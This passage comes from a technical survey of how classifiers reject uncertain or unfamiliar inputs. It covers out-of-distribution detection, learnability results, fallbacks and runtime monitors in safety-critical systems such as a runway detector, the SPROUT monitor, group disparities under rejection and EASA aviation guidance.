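Yang and colleagues use a separate pretrained network as a filter. The filter rejects an image if it is too far from its 50th-nearest training image, with the threshold set to accept 99% of the training images. An ordinary rule on the classifier's own embeddings then checks the images that pass. The system must run a second network on every image, and the filter rejects about 1% of known images before the ordinary rule rejects any. The pretrained network must also stay unchanged. In *Beyond the Class Subspace*, fine-tuning DINOv2 on the known classes raised the share of known images lost for other domains from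 1.1% to 22.3%.

Results improve only slowly as the pretrained network gets larger. Li and colleagues tested models up to the largest version of DINOv2, and even with its embeddings, their linear classifier's AUROC was more than 5 percentage points below perfect for unknown images similar to ImageNet.

#### Training on unknown examples

Designers can also train the network to give uncertain predictions on a collection of unknown images. When Li and colleagues did this with a CIFAR-10 network, detection improved on most sets of new classes but not on handwritten digits, which differed greatly from the added images. The network also became less accurate on known inputs, and its accuracy on altered versions of them fell by more than 10%.

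Adding an "unknown" class has a similar weakness. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as unknown examples. The network correctly classified bottles and cans as unknown, but often misclassified hamsters and mice, which look more like porcupines than like cups.

### Deliberately manipulated inputs

An attacker can make the network mislabel an image by changing it slightly. *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Detection-based Defenses against Adversarial Examples* (Sotgiu, 2023) describes a defense that checks several layers at once for signs of such changes. A separate classifier for each layer gives every class a score, which falls as the layer's values move away from the training data. Another classifier combines these scores, and the system rejects the input if the highest combined score is too low.

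The experiments used a threshold that rejected 10% of unaltered images. Sotgiu developed a faster version that compares each input with a fixed number of prototypes instead of many stored examples. Tests against attackers unaware of a rejection rule overstate the protection it provides.

### When detection can be learned at all

Researchers have also studied whether any algorithm could learn to detect unknown inputs from known examples alone. They call detection learnable if a single algorithm, given enough examples, gets arbitrarily close to the lowest possible error for every combination of known and unknown inputs that their assumptions allow.

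Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) proved in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* that learning to detect unknown inputs is impossible if known and unknown inputs may overlap in any way. It can remain impossible even if they never overlap, so the researchers conclude that no detector will work in every situation. They also found cases where it is possible, including images whose content and style clearly differ from those of the known images.

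*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) examines which additional assumptions are enough to make OOD detection learnable. The last column of the table shows whether the number of examples needed for a given accuracy can be fixed in advance.

| Assumption about known and unknown inputs | Learnable? | Number of examples fixed in advance? |
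|---|---|---|
| They do not overlap | no | no |
| They are more than a fixed distance τ apart | yes | if the known region has a limited size |
| They do not overlap, and one group's density varies smoothly | yes | if the known region has a limited size |
| They do not overlap, and the known region is convex | no, in two or more dimensions | no |
| As above, and the known inputs have a density | yes | no |

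Neighbour distances can work when there is a fixed gap between known and unknown inputs. If every unknown input is more than τ away from every known one, any input within τ of a training example must be known. Garov and Chaudhuri's procedure then accepts exactly these inputs, so it is a nearest-neighbour rule with k = 1 and a threshold of τ. It never accepts an unknown input, and it rejects fewer known ones as the training set grows.

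But a rule on embeddings needs this gap in the embedding space, and feature collapse can remove it even when the original inputs are far apart. The procedure also requires knowing τ. However, a designer who has only known examples can measure how many correct predictions a threshold rejects but not how many unknown inputs it accepts.

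## Rejection in safety-critical systems

When a classifier rejects its output, the system needs another source for the answer or a safe way to act without one. *Fail-Controlled Classifiers* (Khokhar, Zoppi and colleagues, 2025) describes several fallbacks. A car that rejects its reading of a road sign can consult GPS data, alert the driver or brake. A train can stop, because railway systems already treat a component that produces no output for many cycles as faulty. An aircraft needs a way to keep flying safely without the answer, since it can't stop in mid-air.

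### When a fallback makes the system safer

Rejection reduces errors only if the fallback is wrong less often on the rejected cases than the network is. In the earlier example of 1,000 predictions with 80 errors, the rule rejects 100 predictions, half of them wrong, and misses the other 30 errors. If a doctor reviews the 100 rejected cases and gets 10 wrong, the system makes 40 errors in total instead of 80. If the doctor gets 50 wrong, the total is 80 again.

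Designers have to measure the fallback's error rate on rejected cases, which are often harder than average. Fog that makes a camera unreliable may also prevent the driver from reading the sign. A second network trained on similar images may repeat the first one's mistakes, so Khokhar and colleagues choose groups of classifiers partly by how rarely they all get the same input wrong.

The fallback also has to work in time. If a driver takes 5 seconds to resume control, a car moving at 20 metres per second travels 100 metres before then. A sign reader can reject a few images of the same sign if it still recognises the sign early enough to brake. A pedestrian detector has less time, so a rejection may have to trigger emergency braking at once. Braking has its own risks, and half of the rejections in the example would trigger it unnecessarily.

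When people handle the rejected cases, their capacity limits the rejection rate. If a clinic's network makes 1,000 predictions a day and its doctors can review 60, a rule that rejects 100 adds 40 cases a day to the backlog. The clinic then has to loosen the threshold so that the rule rejects only the 60 most suspicious predictions, even if Chow's rule would reject more.

The choice of threshold can greatly change this workload. In Graf and colleagues' mouse-liver images, setting a separate threshold for each class would leave a pathologist far fewer known lesions to check, but would let more unfamiliar abnormalities pass unchecked.

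### Three monitors for a runway detector

An April 2026 study, *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, tested rejection on a network that finds the runway in images taken during landing. A landing system could use the runway's location in the image to compute the aircraft's position. The researchers trained a small object detector, YOLOv5-n, on synthetic images from Google Earth Studio and added three monitors.

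The first monitor checks whether the component is operating in the conditions it was designed for, called its operational design domain (ODD). In this study, the aircraft has to be between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles from the runway, on a descent path of 2.2 to 3.8 degrees, and within set limits for sideways position, roll, pitch and yaw. The monitor would get these values from instruments other than the camera, such as GPS. The ODD also includes clear daylight, but the monitor does not check the weather because the dataset has no record of it.

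The second monitor measures four simple properties of each image: brightness, saturation, entropy (how varied the pixel values are) and the amount of edges. It rejects an image if any property is more extreme than in nearly all the training images.

The third monitor is a box monitor that checks the values just before the network's output for signs that the network itself has gone wrong.

Many papers would call a box monitor or an embedding distance an OOD detector. The researchers put such rules in the third group because an embedding depends on both the image and how the network processes it. If the embedding is unusual, the image may be unfamiliar, or the network may have processed a familiar one incorrectly. They therefore reserve the term OOD monitoring for tests on the input itself and judge embedding rules by the errors they catch.

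The monitors run one after another. The first two don't need the network's output, so they can reject an image before the detector runs. The check on operating conditions comes first because the training data should represent only situations within those conditions. Only 64% of the 12,212 images in the original training set were within the limits for position and attitude, so the researchers removed the rest before training.

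#### Measuring safety and availability

The study describes each monitor by three shares of all predictions:

safety gain = wrong predictions rejected / all predictions

residual hazard = wrong predictions accepted / all predictions

availability cost = correct predictions rejected / all predictions

In the example of 1,000 predictions with 80 errors, the rule rejects 50 wrong and 50 correct predictions and accepts 30 wrong ones. Its safety gain is 5%, its residual hazard 3% and its availability cost 5%. Safety gain and residual hazard always add up to the error rate without a monitor, here 8%. Residual hazard is the same as the generalised risk of Traub and colleagues. Dividing availability cost by safety gain gives the number of correct predictions rejected for each wrong one, here 1.

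#### Results on ordinary images

The test set contained 2,212 synthetic images, each showing one of 79 runways, none of which appeared in training. The researchers counted an image as an error if the detector missed the runway or drew a wrong box. A box was correct only if its overlap with the true box was at least 70% of the area the two covered together. By this strict standard, the detector was wrong on 20.2% of the images.

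The last two columns of the table follow from the published figures.

| Monitors | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Correct lost per error removed | Error rate among accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% | – | 20.2% |
| Operating conditions | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% | 3.5 | 19.6% |
| Input distribution | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 3.7 | 19.9% |
| Box monitor | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% | 1.7 | 18.1% |
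| Conditions and input | 7.4% | 12.7% | 27.5% | 3.7 | 19.5% |
| Conditions and box | 7.4% | 12.7% | 20.3% | 2.7 | 17.6% |
| Input and box | 7.1% | 13.1% | 20.2% | 2.8 | 18.0% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% | 3.2 | 17.7% |

Together, the monitors caught 48% of the errors (about 215 of 447) but also rejected about 688 correct detections. The error rate among accepted images therefore fell only from 20.2% to 17.7%. Rejecting the same number of images at random would have caught 41% of the errors.

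About 38% of the images the box monitor rejected were errors, compared with 22% for each of the other two monitors, barely above the 20.2% expected from random rejection. Adding the input monitor to the other two removed more errors but did not lower the error rate among accepted images.

The researchers conclude that the monitors complement each other, because their combined safety gain is close to the sum of their separate gains. This is weaker evidence than it seems, since the gains would nearly add up even if no monitor specialised in a particular kind of error. Three monitors that caught 23%, 20% and 20% of the errors independently of one another would together catch about 51%, slightly more than these three did.

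The table may make the operating-condition monitor look worse than it is, because it counts rejecting test images from outside the planned conditions as lost availability. The system should not operate in those conditions even if the detector happens to be right. Among the images that passed this monitor, the box monitor rejected a further 9% and lowered the error rate from 19.6% to 17.6%.

The researchers say that availability is still too low for safety-critical use. They also treated each image separately. During a real landing, consecutive images look alike, so rejections would probably come in long runs, and the pilot or another instrument would have to fill in throughout each one.

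#### Results on altered images

The researchers then altered all 2,212 images in five ways, each at three strengths, which gives 15 settings. The alterations do not affect the recorded position of the aircraft, so the operating-condition monitor cannot detect them. The table compares the other two monitors in four of these settings. Each figure is a share of all images.

| Alteration | Errors without a monitor | Input monitor: errors rejected | Input monitor: correct rejected | Box monitor: errors rejected | Box monitor: correct rejected |
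|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light fog | 24.2% | 8.9% | 31.1% | 5.0% | 7.6% |
| Medium frosted blur | 38.6% | 6.0% | 13.4% | 6.2% | 10.8% |
| Strong brightening | 60.5% | 60.5% | 39.5% | 20.4% | 9.8% |
| Strong noise | 81.6% | 81.6% | 18.4% | 4.7% | 8.5% |

In six of the 15 settings, the input monitor caught every error, but only by rejecting at least 99.8% of the images. The researchers consider this acceptable because such images are rare. Their view is reasonable if the fallback can take over for as long as the fog or the camera fault lasts. The monitor was much less sensitive to frosted blur, and it missed most of the errors when the blur was of medium strength.

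The box monitor did worse than random rejection on images with strong noise. Only 36% of the images it rejected were errors, while 82% of all the noisy images were. The researchers attribute its weakness on altered images to its dependence on a network that the alterations also disturb, and they recommend filtering out clearly unfamiliar images first. The monitor's design may also contribute. It checks the values behind each detection, so if noise hides the runway and the detector finds nothing, there may be no values to check.

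### Classifiers designed to reject rather than err

Safety engineers distinguish between a component that gives a wrong answer and one that gives no answer, because the rest of the system can detect a missing answer and respond to it. Khokhar and colleagues call a classifier built on this principle fail-controlled. They measure it by the same three shares as the runway study but give them different names.

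In one test, a random forest had to recognise attacks in network traffic, including three types absent from its training data. It misclassified 12.3% of cases. Adding checks on its inputs and its confidence reduced the errors to 2.5% of all cases, but the system rejected 22.3% of cases, and the random forest had classified 56% of those correctly. The system therefore lost about 1.3 correct predictions for each error it removed. On a dataset of control-system failures, the same design removed nearly all the errors and rejected almost nothing else.

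The tests also show why a confidence threshold does not transfer from one classifier to another. On the network traffic, a threshold of 80% rejected 62% of the predictions from a logistic regression model but none from a decision tree, whose confidence was always 100%.

Rejected cases can also go to another classifier. In a design called recovery blocks, a second classifier receives the cases the first rejects, a third receives those the second rejects, and so on. Khokhar and colleagues recommend putting classifiers with few undetected errors first, even if they reject often. If the last classifier never rejects, the chain always gives an answer, but it also passes on that classifier's errors.

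#### SPROUT

Khokhar, Zoppi and colleagues (2026), in *Design, framework and benchmark of safety monitors for black-box classifiers*, present SPROUT, a monitor that combines several signs of uncertainty. It needs only a classifier's inputs and outputs, so it also works when designers have no access to the embeddings:

1. Compute a set of uncertainty measures for the prediction.
2. Pass them to a second classifier, trained to recognise combinations of measures that accompany errors.
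3. Accept or reject the prediction according to this classifier's output.

SPROUT uses nine kinds of measure, though not every version includes all of them. Two use the softmax output. Others check whether input values lie in their usual ranges, whether the classifier gives the nearest training examples the same label, and whether other classifiers agree. Another measures how well an autoencoder, a network that compresses and reconstructs its input, reproduces the case.

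The tests covered 31 tabular datasets, including some on network attacks and hardware failures, and four image datasets. The second classifier was never tested on datasets it had learned from, so it could not simply memorise where a particular classifier fails.

SPROUT's best result was on SDN20, a dataset of network attacks, where a logistic regression model was wrong in 22.63% of cases. SPROUT rejected 22.64% of the model's predictions, including all the errors. Out of 10,000 predictions, that would be 2,263 errors and one correct prediction.

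This result probably comes largely from the measures of agreement, which compare the model with stronger classifiers such as XGBoost, which combines many decision trees. If XGBoost is right wherever logistic regression is wrong, a designer could use XGBoost's answers directly and reject nothing. The main results compare SPROUT only with a classifier that has no monitor, so they do not show how much SPROUT improves on a simple confidence threshold.

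SPROUT's results on images were mixed. On photographs of food, it reduced one network's errors from 16.7% to 3.3% of all predictions. It caught almost all errors on CIFAR-10 but only a small share on photographs of flowers and faces. On another dataset of network attacks, SPROUT rejected about as many predictions as one classifier got wrong, but many errors remained, so a substantial share of the rejected predictions were correct.

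Agreement with other classifiers was also the most influential kind of measure. In the image version, it accounted for 59% of the second classifier's total feature importance, and the two softmax measures for another 33%. In the version for labelled tables, the labels of nearest neighbours accounted for only 0.4%. Those neighbours came from the raw inputs, so this is weak evidence about neighbours in an embedding space.

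Running the additional classifiers makes a prediction take four to five times as long, which leaves less time for the fallback.

### Unequal effects on different groups

Rejection can make a system more accurate on average but less reliable for some of the people who depend on it. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa et al., 2020) studied this on five datasets. In one, the task is to recognise pleural effusion (fluid around the lung) in 156,848 chest X-rays. Doctors commonly treat it with a chest tube, so a network can learn to look for the tube. It may then miss the condition in patients without a tube, who need the diagnosis most because they may still be untreated.

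Rejection can make this worse. The margin of a prediction is its confidence if it is right and the negative of its confidence if it is wrong, where zero confidence means that the network is undecided. A confidence threshold τ accepts right predictions with a margin of at least τ and wrong predictions with a margin of at most −τ.

Suppose the margins in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The average margin is 1 for most patients and −0.5 for patients who have an effusion but no tube. The table shows the results for τ = 1.

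| Patients | Accuracy without rejection | Accuracy with rejection | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most patients | 84% | 96% | 52% |
| Effusion, no tube | 31% | 18% | 38% |

If the second group makes up a tenth of all patients, average accuracy rises from 79% to 90%, although accuracy for that group falls by almost half. More of its members also have to wait for a human reviewer. With bell curves of this kind, rejection raises accuracy for a group that starts above 50% and lowers it for one that starts below. Jones and colleagues proved more generally that, for symmetric margin distributions, whether accuracy steadily rises or falls as the threshold gets stricter depends only on the accuracy without rejection and on a condition on the distribution's shape.

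In their hair-colour recognition test, accuracy for the worst-off group fell steadily as the system rejected more photographs. In three of the datasets, including the X-rays, it sometimes rose and sometimes fell. In a test of whether one sentence follows from another, accepting only half of the predictions raised accuracy from 65% to 75% for the worst-off group and from 77% to 95% for the next-worst group, which widened the gap between them from 12 to 20 percentage points.

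The gap shrank substantially when training used group labels to make accuracy similar across groups before any rejection. Rejecting uncertain predictions then improved accuracy for every group. Designers can use this remedy only if they know each training example's group.

These experiments used softmax confidence and Monte Carlo dropout. Embedding rules can treat groups unequally for a different reason, because correct predictions for a rare group often have atypical embeddings. Two later methods address this for distance rules. Zohrabi and colleagues (2025) add prototypes for unusual backgrounds, and Graf and colleagues (2026) set a separate threshold for each class. Both methods need examples of the rare group.

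### What aviation guidance asks for

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has published guidance on machine learning in stages. Its 2024 concept paper includes the operational design domain, a concept EASA developed for data-driven AI. Designers are to specify the conditions in which a component should work, including restrictions on environment, geography or time of day. The runway study cites EASA's recommendation to collect training data that represent these conditions and its emphasis on monitoring for out-of-distribution inputs. *CoDANN II*, a report by EASA and the company Daedalean, covers runtime monitoring and out-of-distribution detection for a network that spots other aircraft.

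*Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) notes that EASA's guidance sets high-level objectives but offers little help in turning assumptions about a system's operation into requirements for its network. The runway study had this problem. Its planned conditions included clear weather, but nothing in its data could be used to check for it.

In November 2025, EASA proposed more detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, in response to the European Union's AI Act. In a paper for a September 2026 conference, EASA (2026) presented them alongside a third issue of the concept paper. Both were still proposals. According to EASA, the third issue extends to "advanced automation", in which the human user may be remote or absent. Designers of such systems cannot rely on a pilot in the cockpit to take over after a rejection, so they need a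 fallback that is safe without one.
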